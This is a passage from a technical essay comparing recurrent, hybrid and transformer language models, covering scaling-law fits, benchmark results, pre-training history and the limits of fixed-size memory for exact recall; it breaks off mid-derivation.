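The example is also simpler than usual because its two keys are at right angles. At most 96 keys of 96 numbers each can all be at right angles to one another, and with more keys than that, entries start to interfere with each other. Real layers use many state matrices side by side. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory each kind of layer needs. Its Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 matrices of 192 by 96 numbers, or 553,000 numbers in total, whereas an LSTM layer with 4,096 units has 4,096 numbers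 in its cell state. An attention layer that shares keys and values among its heads stores 67 million numbers for a text of 32,000 tokens, 121 times as many as the Gated DeltaNet layer. The newer recurrent layers therefore have far more room than an LSTM, but they still have to compress a long text.

### Recurrent models without attention

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest scaling comparison of a purely recurrent model with transformers. It comes from Linz, where Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, works. It covers 672 training runs, 380 with xLSTMs and 292 with Llama 2-style transformers. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of web text, mostly in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The largest run took 8.5 × 10²² operations, more than a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. The xLSTMs used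 only the matrix cell, alternating with feed-forward layers.

At every level of compute, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. Beck and colleagues also fitted a power law to the losses at several fixed ratios of training tokens to parameters:

| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's exponent | −0.050 | −0.048 | −0.047 | −0.048 | −0.049 |
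| xLSTM's exponent | −0.047 | −0.046 | −0.046 | −0.047 | −0.047 |

The transformer's exponent is slightly larger in absolute value at every ratio. This could mean that the xLSTM's lead would eventually disappear, but it could also come from fitting the curves to total loss, which includes the irreducible part. A model closer to the minimum has less left to gain, so its total loss falls more slowly in percentage terms even if its reducible loss falls just as fast. In an invented example where two models have losses of 2.50 and 2.55, an irreducible loss of 1.9, and the same exponent for reducible loss, the better model's exponent for total loss is about 6% smaller. The xLSTM's exponent is smaller than the transformer's by the same amount at 22 tokens per parameter, so the xLSTM may well scale as fast. The plain LSTM's exponent for reducible loss was 28% smaller than the transformer's.

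Part of the xLSTM's lead depends on text length. A transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, so its matrices take 24*d*² operations per token in the forward pass. For a text of *T* tokens, comparing positions and mixing their values adds 2*Td* operations per token on average, which is *T*/(12*d*) of the matrix operations. With 8,192 tokens, this adds 89% at a width of 768 but only 17% at 4,096. The xLSTM's computation per token doesn't grow with text length, so on long texts the same compute can train a larger model. Beck and colleagues found that the best transformer for a given amount of compute became much smaller as texts grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

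The xLSTM did better than the transformers even at 2,048 tokens, so cheaper arithmetic on long texts probably isn't the whole explanation. Any part of its lead that does come from cheaper arithmetic should shrink as models get wider, unless their texts get longer too. The training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM, and the transformers might have done somewhat better with a recipe of their own. Several of the researchers also work for NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code.

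Beck and colleagues measured only loss, and an earlier experiment at NVIDIA shows why loss alone is not enough. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained the original Mamba from 2023, its successor Mamba-2, a transformer and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same data with the same settings. The average in the table covers the four multiple-choice tests used for ParaRNN and an easier set of science questions. For MMLU, each prompt included five solved examples before the question.

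| Model | Training tokens | Average of five tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.1 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.6 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 70.7 | 53.6 |

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was slightly ahead of the transformer on the first five tests and 17 points behind on MMLU. Waleffe and colleagues traced the gap to the format of the questions. MMLU lists four answers labelled A to D and the model has to respond with a letter, so it must link the right answer to its label. When they left out the list and scored the text of each answer, Mamba-2 got 38.2% right and the transformer 39.2%. Mamba-2 seemed to have nearly the same knowledge as the transformer, and with 3.5 trillion training tokens it learned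 most of what the format required.

The Mamba models also had trouble recalling exact details from a text, and more training did not fix this. In one test, the models read a made-up phone book and then had to give one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on. Both Mamba models started to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, as we would expect from a memory that stores a compressed version of the text.

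Another recurrent design, RWKV-7, is weaker evidence. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.9 billion parameters with a more general form of the delta rule. They reported that the largest matched the best models of about 3 billion parameters on English tests after training on far fewer tokens. However, those other models had different data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network's design.

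*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng et al., 2024) stripped the LSTM and the GRU of everything that prevents parallel training, producing the minLSTM and the minGRU. The minGRU has the same recurrence as the simple recurrent unit of 2017. In a character-level test on about a million characters of Shakespeare, the loss was 1.548 for the minGRU, 1.555 for the minLSTM and 1.547 for the transformer. This test is too small to show much about how the networks would compare on trillions of tokens. But the minGRU needs nothing that was unknown in 2017, which suggests that part of this research could have happened then.

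### Mostly recurrent models with some attention

Hybrid models with mostly recurrent layers and a few attention layers are the closest real counterpart to the models of a world without the transformer. Merity's and Lei's models had this form, but they were small, and no one fitted a curve relating their performance to compute.

The hybrid that Waleffe and colleagues trained had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, so one in seven of its sequence layers used attention. They chose this share after training models of 130 million parameters with different amounts of attention. Loss was lowest when about 8% of all layers used attention, and models of 840 million parameters gave the same result.

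The 8-billion-parameter hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. On MMLU it started behind, caught up after 1.5 trillion tokens and finished 3.5 points ahead. Its four attention layers were also enough for it to look up numbers in a phone book, and after extra training on long texts it did so correctly even with phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. It did less well on three tests that required combining information from several documents.

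Hardware was no obstacle either. On 1,024 H100 GPUs, the hybrid used 29.9% of the chips' peak speed and the transformer 30.7%.

*Jamba* (2024) had found the same ranking in shorter runs a few months earlier. At 7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, a pure transformer and a pure Mamba model had similar training losses, and a hybrid had a lower loss throughout training. A hybrid also did best at 1.3 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens.

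The next large comparison, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company trained a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The model's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, is Gated DeltaNet with a separate forgetting rate for each entry of the key, so it can keep some kinds of content while clearing others. Every fourth sequence layer used full attention instead.

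They also varied the number of recurrent layers per attention layer in smaller models with 16 layers, all trained with the same compute. The validation text in this experiment differed in style from the training text:

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
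| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

A 16-layer model with 15 recurrent layers and one attention layer came within 1% of full attention's validation perplexity. This fits the results of Merity and Lei, who got nearly all of the benefit from a single attention layer in much smaller models.

The best ratio, 3 to 1, lowered validation loss by 0.02 nats relative to full attention. If total loss scales with compute to the power of about −0.05, as in Beck and colleagues' fits, this is equivalent to training the full-attention model with about 1.25 times as much compute. The gain is small, and a transformer with its own tuning might have closed some of the gap, since all the models used the same settings.

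The main experiment in *Kimi Linear* compared three models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the full-attention model scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9, and Kimi Linear scored 51.0. Replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet therefore made little difference to this score, and most of Kimi Linear's gain came from its better recurrent layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the same change of recurrent layer lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised MMLU-Pro by 5 points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Recurrent layers were evidently still improving in 2025, eight years after the transformer was introduced.

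### A compute curve for a hybrid

Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, made the most thorough comparison so far of a hybrid with a transformer. They had already trained a 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, on about 6 trillion tokens. For Olmo Hybrid, they replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the rest of the design and most of the training recipe.

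Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Both models use about the same number of operations per token, so Olmo 3 needed about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss and about 2.0 times as much to reach the same MMLU score. After the first stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 compared with 23.3) but lower in programming (17.1 compared with 19.6). After a second stage on selected data, it scored higher in all five subject areas, by 0.8 to 3.6 points.

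Only a quarter of Olmo 3's layers, however, attended to the whole text. Merrill and colleagues replaced the others, which attended only to the last 4,096 tokens, a common way to save memory. The experiment therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet is better than attention with a limited window. *Kimi Linear* tested a stronger claim, since its baseline had full attention in every layer. Olmo Hybrid also had slightly more parameters than Olmo 3, 7.0 billion compared with 6.8 billion.

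Merrill and colleagues then trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter, with the same data and optimizer. They fitted the losses of each network to

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

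The clearest difference was in *B*, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid when both exponents were fixed at 0.22. The 95% intervals did not overlap. If data is the only bottleneck, the hybrid needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.8 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Under the full fit, the projected reduction is 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 at 7 billion and 1.9 at 70 billion. The 7-billion figure is reasonably close to the 1.5 observed on web text.

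The purely recurrent model also had lower losses than the transformer across most of the tested range. In the projections, it needs about 20% more tokens than the transformer at 1 billion parameters but about 40% fewer at 70 billion. A recurrent network without attention may therefore match transformers in loss, though the phone-book test shows that a model can do so and still have a specific weakness.

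The fits also give a scaling exponent for compute. If a laboratory divides its compute between size and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of −*ab*/(*a* + *b*). With all the values left free, this works out as follows:

| Network | *a* | *b* | Scaling exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | −0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | −0.111 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.183 | 0.227 | −0.101 |

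The hybrid's exponent is 4% smaller than the transformer's in absolute value, and the purely recurrent model's is 12% smaller. Merrill and colleagues consider the differences in *a* and *b* too small to distinguish statistically. The fits also use a separate irreducible loss for each network, although it should be the same for all of them. The exponents alone are therefore not enough to tell which network would be ahead at much larger scale.

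### The largest hybrids, and a return to full attention

Several companies now use hybrids for their main models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The largest has 397 billion parameters and 60 sequence layers, 15 of which use full attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models, which followed the work of Waleffe and colleagues, have a smaller share of attention layers, about 8% of the total.

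The largest open hybrid is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 outperformed most of the models it was tested against but trailed two leading proprietary ones, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain reflects the new layers together with sparser experts, new links between layers, and better data and training, so it does not measure the effect of the hybrid design alone.

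Moonshot kept the recurrent layers when it updated Kimi K3 in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro has the same 69 recurrent layers, but each of its other 24 layers attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier positions instead of all of them. None of the layers now uses full attention, compared with about a quarter in K3, though any earlier token can still be selected.

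MiniMax, also in China, moved away from hybrids. Its models of early 2025 had seven linear layers for every full-attention layer, but its M2 model that October used only full attention. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025), MiniMax explained that its hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests but were clearly worse at complicated multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The software for linear layers was also less mature, for example in storing the state at low precision and in reusing computation when prompts begin with the same text.

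The software problem is temporary. Moonshot had the same problem and wrote its own program for reusing such work with K3. The reasoning problem is more troubling, because it appeared only at a scale where few companies run controlled comparisons, and ordinary tests missed it. MiniMax's linear layers were an older type without the delta rule, so newer layers might not have the same weakness. K3's results on long programming tasks are some evidence that they don't, but no one has published a matched transformer of K3's size for comparison.

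### From GPT-3's compute to the frontier

The largest like-for-like comparisons used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Waleffe and colleagues' longer hybrid run took about 1.8 × 10²³ operations and Olmo Hybrid took about 2.3 × 10²³. If K3 trained on 20 trillion tokens, it took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about fifty times as many as Olmo Hybrid.

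Suppose a hybrid and a transformer are equally good at Olmo Hybrid's compute and have the same irreducible loss. If the hybrid's scaling exponent is 4% smaller, then after a hundredfold increase in compute it would use only 1.2 times as much compute as a transformer with the same loss. For a purely recurrent model with an exponent 12% smaller, the multiple would be about 1.7. For the plain LSTM, whose exponent is 28% smaller, it would be 3.6, in addition to the large disadvantage the LSTM would already have at the starting point. So parity at GPT-3's compute makes a large gap at the frontier unlikely, unless the curves bend beyond the tested range.

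Results from small models can't rule out such a bend. Merrill and colleagues used their fit to predict a loss of 2.05 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, and the actual loss was 2.02. That error is about as large as the difference between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters. At 10²² operations, they project a 0.04-nat advantage for the hybrid, with a 95% interval from a 0.06-nat disadvantage to a 0.14-nat advantage.

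The speed advantage of recurrent layers also depends on the length of the text. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), earlier work found that linear recurrent layers run faster than full attention only on texts of about 8,000 tokens or more. Most language models of 2018 to 2022 read shorter texts, so researchers would have gained little speed by choosing these layers over attention.

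For the 2017-attention version, the most useful missing experiment is a hybrid with 2017's recurrent layers, trained at this scale. The ParaRNN results hint at what it might show. In models with similar 7-billion-parameter backbones and no attention, Mamba2's loss was about 0.06 nats lower than that of the altered LSTM, whose state is a vector rather than a matrix. That gap is small compared with the plain LSTM's deficit on web text, which suggests that much of the deficit came from the rest of the network and its training rather than from the LSTM's small memory.

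## Which other advances depended on the transformer

Recurrent models now rival transformers, but their designers could draw on years of transformer research. The success of these models is evidence about a world without the transformer only if researchers there could have found the same techniques. Techniques that predate the transformer did not depend on it. For later ones, it matters whether they needed a transformer or only a large training run.

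### What researchers already had in June 2017

Most parts of a recent recurrent model are older than the transformer, and researchers had already used them in recurrent or convolutional networks.

| Technique | Introduced | Early use without a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 1997 | The LSTM itself |
| Adam | 2014 | LSTM text classifiers, 2016 |
| Subword tokens | 2015 | Google's LSTM translator, 2016 |
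| Residual connections | 2015 | Dauphin and colleagues' convolutional language model, 2016 |
| Layer normalization | 2016 | Recurrent sentence encoders, 2016 |

Subword tokens let a model spell out a rare word in pieces instead of storing a separate entry for it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that better tokenizers help as much as a 1.68-fold increase in compute, but they consider it highly uncertain.

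The matrix state of the newer recurrent layers goes back even further, to the "fast weights" that Jürgen Schmidhuber, later a co-inventor of the LSTM, described in the early 1990s. One network changes the weights of another as it reads, by adding products of two vectors that it computes from the input. Mamba-2, the xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet all write to their memory this way.

Gundlach and colleagues credit mixtures of experts with a twofold gain, a figure they take from other studies. By January 2017, researchers were also using mixtures of experts between LSTM layers. These models already alternated recurrent and feed-forward layers, as most of the recent recurrent models do.

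### Refinements made after 2017

The original transformer added each layer's input to its output and then normalized the sum. Later designers normalized the layer's input instead, so that the shortcut carrying the input past each layer runs through the whole stack without rescaling. This makes deep stacks easier to train, and it would help a deep stack of recurrent layers for the same reason. Image recognition researchers had made a similar change in 2016.

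Modern gated feed-forward layers descend from the gated convolutions of Dauphin and colleagues. If the window of such a convolution shrinks to one position, and we leave out the offsets, it computes

$$(xW)\odot\sigma(xV)$$

SwiGLU, the version of the gated linear unit used in many current models, replaces the sigmoid gate σ(*z*) with *z*σ(*z*). Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that it worked well in a transformer, but he could have run the same comparison in any network with feed-forward layers.

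Rotary position encoding depends on attention. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between them. Recurrent networks would have little need for it, because a recurrent layer already captures word order.

In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the four changes from the retro to the modern transformer brought only a 1.33-fold gain. The gains from separate changes also overlap, since multiplying them, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. So we cannot work out how much these refinements would have improved an LSTM by multiplying their individual gains in a transformer.

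Finding the rules for dividing compute between model size and data required large training runs, but not transformers. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues measured how the best size for an LSTM grows with the amount of training data. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 was wrong, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022, concluding that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues list the reasons that later work found for the error: Kaplan and colleagues used small models, left embeddings out of the parameter count, and gave every run a warm-up of the same length.

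The mistake made little difference within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and became serious only in much larger runs. A laboratory that trained LSTMs could have made a similar mistake and noticed it just as late.

### Linear attention before the transformer

Linear attention looks like the later advance that most clearly needed the transformer, because its best-known version, from 2020, turns a transformer's attention into a recurrent network. In fact de Brébisson and Vincent (2016), in *A Cheap Linear Attention Mechanism with Fast Lookups and Fixed-Size Representations*, derived it from softmax attention nine months before the transformer paper. They started from a recurrent network that reads a document and leaves a state *h*ₜ at every token. With these states as the rows of a matrix *H*, attention for a query *q* is

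$$R = H^{T}\,\mathrm{softmax}(Hq)$$

If we remove the softmax, we can multiply the two copies of *H* first:

$$R = H^{T}(Hq) = (H^{T}H)\,q = Cq,\qquad C=\sum_t h_t h_t^{T}$$

The matrix *C* does not depend on the query, and a program can build it by adding one product per token. Its size stays the same however long the document is. In one test, documents had about 750 words and states had 100 entries. Softmax attention must store 75,000 numbers for such a document, while *C* has 10,000. A look-up with *C* takes about a seventh as much work as one with softmax attention.

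De Brébisson and Vincent also gave a more general update,

$$C_t=\alpha_t C_{t-1}+\beta_t f_t f_t^{T}$$

where *f* is a vector computed from the network's state. This has the same form as Mamba-2's update, except that one vector serves as both key and value. They even let α, β and *f* depend on *Cf*, which indicates how much of the new content is already in the matrix. The delta rule uses nearly the same quantity to decide what to write.

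They tested only a simple case, with α and β fixed at 1 and a gate on *f*. The task was to fill in a missing word in a question about a news article. Softmax attention was the most accurate, followed by the gated matrix, the ungated matrix and no attention. They thought further gates could narrow the gap, and suggested feeding the matrix's output back into the network to make a new kind of recurrent unit.

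The matrix was built on top of a GRU, so training still had to process the text in order. Bradbury and colleagues' quasi-recurrent network removed that constraint two months later, but researchers took years to combine the two ideas into a competitive language model.

Other researchers were also interested in fixed-size memories at the time. *Efficient Attention using a Fixed-Size Memory Representation* (Britz, Guan and Luong, July 2017), published a month after the transformer paper, replaced the stored source sentence in a translation model with a small, fixed set of vectors. The resulting model translated as well as one with ordinary attention and was 20% faster.

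### Pre-training with LSTMs

Pre-training a language model on plain text and then adapting it to a task became standard practice in 2018, with the transformers GPT-1 and BERT. Adaptation that changes the model's own parameters is called fine-tuning. Researchers had first used both steps with LSTMs.

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) at Google trained an LSTM to predict the next word, then fine-tuned it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its error rate was 7.64% according to their table (their text gives 8.98%), compared with 13.5% for an LSTM without pre-training. Pre-training the LSTM to reproduce its input instead gave a slightly lower error rate, 7.24%, and made training much more stable.

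Other researchers soon adopted pre-training. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) used language models to initialize both halves of a recurrent sequence-to-sequence model, the kind used in translation. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) reported that pre-training was very effective on all its data sets.

The best-known early result came from OpenAI in April 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They spent a month training an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. They then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its final state. The classifier got 91.8% of short film reviews right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. One unit, the "sentiment neuron", tracked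 whether a review was positive. On longer film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. Setting its value also made the network write positive or negative reviews.

On reviews of local businesses, using ten thousand times as many labelled examples improved the method's accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues called this a capacity ceiling and suggested that it came from the narrow training data, a focus on the last few sentences of a document, and the frozen network. More varied data would address the first cause and fine-tuning the third, and attention might help with the second.

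Fine-tuning had become much more reliable by January 2018. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) used Merity's plain three-layer LSTM, without attention, in a method called ULMFiT. They pre-trained the model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued on text from the target task, and then trained it to classify. To keep it from forgetting what it had learned, they unfroze one layer at a time, starting at the top, and used smaller learning rates for lower layers. The learning rate rose briefly and then fell for the rest of training, as it now does for most transformers.

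The method reduced errors by 18–24% on most of six classification data sets. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many.

A month later, *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo. The method trained LSTMs to predict text in both directions, froze them, and supplied their internal states to existing systems as extra input. This reduced errors on six language tasks by about 6% to 25%.

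*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) then compared networks used for the same purpose. The table gives scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), working out who did what to whom (roles), finding a sentence's grammatical structure (parsing) and recognizing names. The first row is for older word vectors, which ignore context.

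| Pre-trained network | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Inference | Roles | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 76 | 39.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 151 | 37.5 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 38 | 40.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated convolutions, 16 layers | 67 | 44.5 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

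"Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings" (2018) compared pre-trained LSTMs, a transformer and a convolutional network on four language tasks. Pre-training helped every network, and the choice of network made a much smaller difference. The LSTMs did best on all four tasks, but they had at least twice as many parameters as the transformer, and the transformer ran several times faster. All the networks were trained on the billion-word benchmark, whose sentences are shuffled, so the comparison did not test the LSTM's weakness on long texts.

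The transformer had a clearer advantage in GPT-1, which trained on whole books in stretches of 512 tokens. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the work of Dai and Le and of Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own, and argued that LSTMs had restricted that work to short-range prediction. They also fine-tuned an LSTM in the same way as their transformer. The LSTM scored 5.6 points lower on average, whereas leaving out pre-training lowered the average by 14.8 points. The LSTM had only one layer and the transformer had twelve, so even the 5.6 points may overstate the transformer's advantage.

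Pre-training and fine-tuning would therefore have worked in all three versions of the imagined world, including the fixed-LSTM version. The gains would probably have been smaller on tasks with long texts, unless the LSTMs also had attention.

### Better data

Much of the progress since 2017 may have come from data, which a laboratory could use with any network. The researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He noted that Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He proposed testing this by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

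An experiment from September 2026 compared the effects of better data and better model recipes, using one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Training runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, and the models were tested on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

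The two gains overlap. Their product is 44-fold, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest by only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

The balance between data and recipes may also differ in larger models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering helps them more. Strict filtering can harm a large model by leaving it too little text. Many changes to model recipes were meant to keep large training runs stable or fit them into memory, which brings no benefit in a small run.

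Without the transformer, laboratories could still have collected and filtered the same web pages. If recurrent networks had gained as much from this data as transformers did, much of the progress since 2019 would have happened anyway. The experiment gives some evidence that they would have, because better data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. But it tested only transformers, and an LSTM differs from GPT-2 far more than OLMo 2 does.

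Some of the newest training data would have been harder to produce, because strong language models now write or select much of it. Weaker models can gain a lot by learning from stronger ones. An article in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from BERT's outputs and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the best models were weaker without the transformer, their synthetic data would be worse too, which would further hold back the next models.

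The 3.7-fold gain from model recipes doesn't measure the value of replacing LSTMs with transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. The 49-fold advantage over an LSTM with 10¹⁹ operations is a separate gain. It is extrapolated from Gundlach and colleagues' fits and is based on loss rather than test scores.

Better data doesn't reduce the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM if both networks benefit equally. Both would need less compute to reach a given level of performance, but the ratio between the amounts they need would stay the same.

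### Whether the new recurrent models needed a transformer to copy

The more optimistic of two possible readings of the recurrent revival is that good recurrent models were within reach all along. Gated matrix memories, gates computed from the input alone, and feed-forward layers between recurrent ones all existed by early 2017, and the parallel scan was decades old. Several groups were also working on the same two problems, slow sequential training and small memory, within about a year of each other, so a solution is unlikely to have depended on one paper about something else.

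The other reading is that these parts were of little use until researchers learned from transformers how to combine them. The xLSTM uses techniques from transformer-based language models, and ParaRNN puts its recurrent cells into a transformer's backbone. Researchers also got a target loss, tested settings and software from work on transformers.

The history of fine-tuning supports this second reading to some extent. Dai and Le had a working method in 2015, yet Howard and Ruder wrote in 2018 that people still didn't know how to fine-tune language models effectively, and that this had prevented wider use. So a good idea can go largely unused for years for lack of a reliable recipe. However, the recipe that solved the problem was for a plain LSTM and came just over two years after Dai and Le's method.

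That seems a better guide to the delay than the seven years between de Brébisson and Vincent's gated matrix and Mamba. For most of that time, researchers had transformers that worked well and little reason to improve anything else. Without transformers, far more of them would have worked on recurrent networks, and by assumption they would have had the same compute. They would probably have found most of the same techniques, though not necessarily by 2023. The copying reading is a good reason to expect that their first large models would have been less well tuned than the xLSTM or Olmo Hybrid.

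## Capabilities that might have stalled

A poorly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one, and most language model capabilities improve as loss falls. Without the transformer, these capabilities would have arrived later, once laboratories had enough compute to reach the loss they require. But a fixed-size state could rule out a capability at any loss, in which case more compute would not bring it.

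We can tell the two cases apart by comparing models with about the same loss. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had a slightly lower perplexity at a given size. On a phone-book test like the one Waleffe and colleagues used, the smallest transformer did better than the largest Mamba when the book had 70 or more entries. Higher loss cannot explain this failure, because Mamba's loss was generally lower.

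### Skills that would probably have arrived late

In the GPT-1 paper, the gap between the fine-tuned transformer and the fine-tuned LSTM averaged 5.6 points but varied widely across the eight language tasks. The tasks use different scoring scales, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 45.4 | 30.3 |
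| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 82.0 | 71.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 81.8 | 73.7 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Are two questions equivalent? (QQP) | 70.3 | 68.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE, a small data set) | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 82.3 | 83.2 |

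The LSTM trails the transformer most in judging single sentences, where there is little distant text to forget. Lower overall quality therefore explains this gap better than forgetting does, and having one layer against the transformer's twelve is enough to explain the lower quality. Some of the other large gaps are in tasks that compare two sentences. In these tasks an LSTM has to keep the first sentence in its state while it reads the second, so memory may matter even over a few dozen words.

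Radford and colleagues also tested the transformer and the LSTM without any fine-tuning. For example, to classify a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. The transformer's scores on such tests rose steadily during pre-training, while the LSTM's varied more. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer's design helps with transfer. The result does not suggest that an LSTM can't do tasks it was never trained for. The sentiment neuron of 2017 had already shown that predicting text can teach an LSTM something useful for another task.

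### What LSTMs did with distant text

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues measured how much earlier text an LSTM language model used. They shuffled, replaced or removed earlier words and recorded how much the perplexity rose. On the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, the model used about 200 tokens of context on average. It was very sensitive to word order within the most recent sentence, but beyond about 50 tokens the order made no difference, and the model seemed to retain only the rough topic.

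These were small data sets, and an LSTM with far more text and a longer training signal might well use more context. But the result fits what Kaplan and colleagues found for later tokens. It also shows that repeating a name, a number or a line of code from earlier in a long text would suffer more than staying on subject, which takes only a rough idea of the topic.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that a neural cache, the look-up over stored states that Merity and colleagues also used, especially helped models copy words from this distant part of the text. So the remedy was already in use in 2017, though it was added to models after they were trained.

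### A limit on exact recall

A random ten-digit phone number contains log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits of information, so a phone book with 1,000 of them contains about 33,200 bits. A network whose state consists of 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each can store at most 32,768 bits. There are therefore more possible phone books than states, so some different books must leave the network in the same state, and from then on it gives the same answers for those books.

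Jelassi and colleagues prove this in general. If a state has *M* bits and the text consists of *L* random tokens from an alphabet of *D*, then

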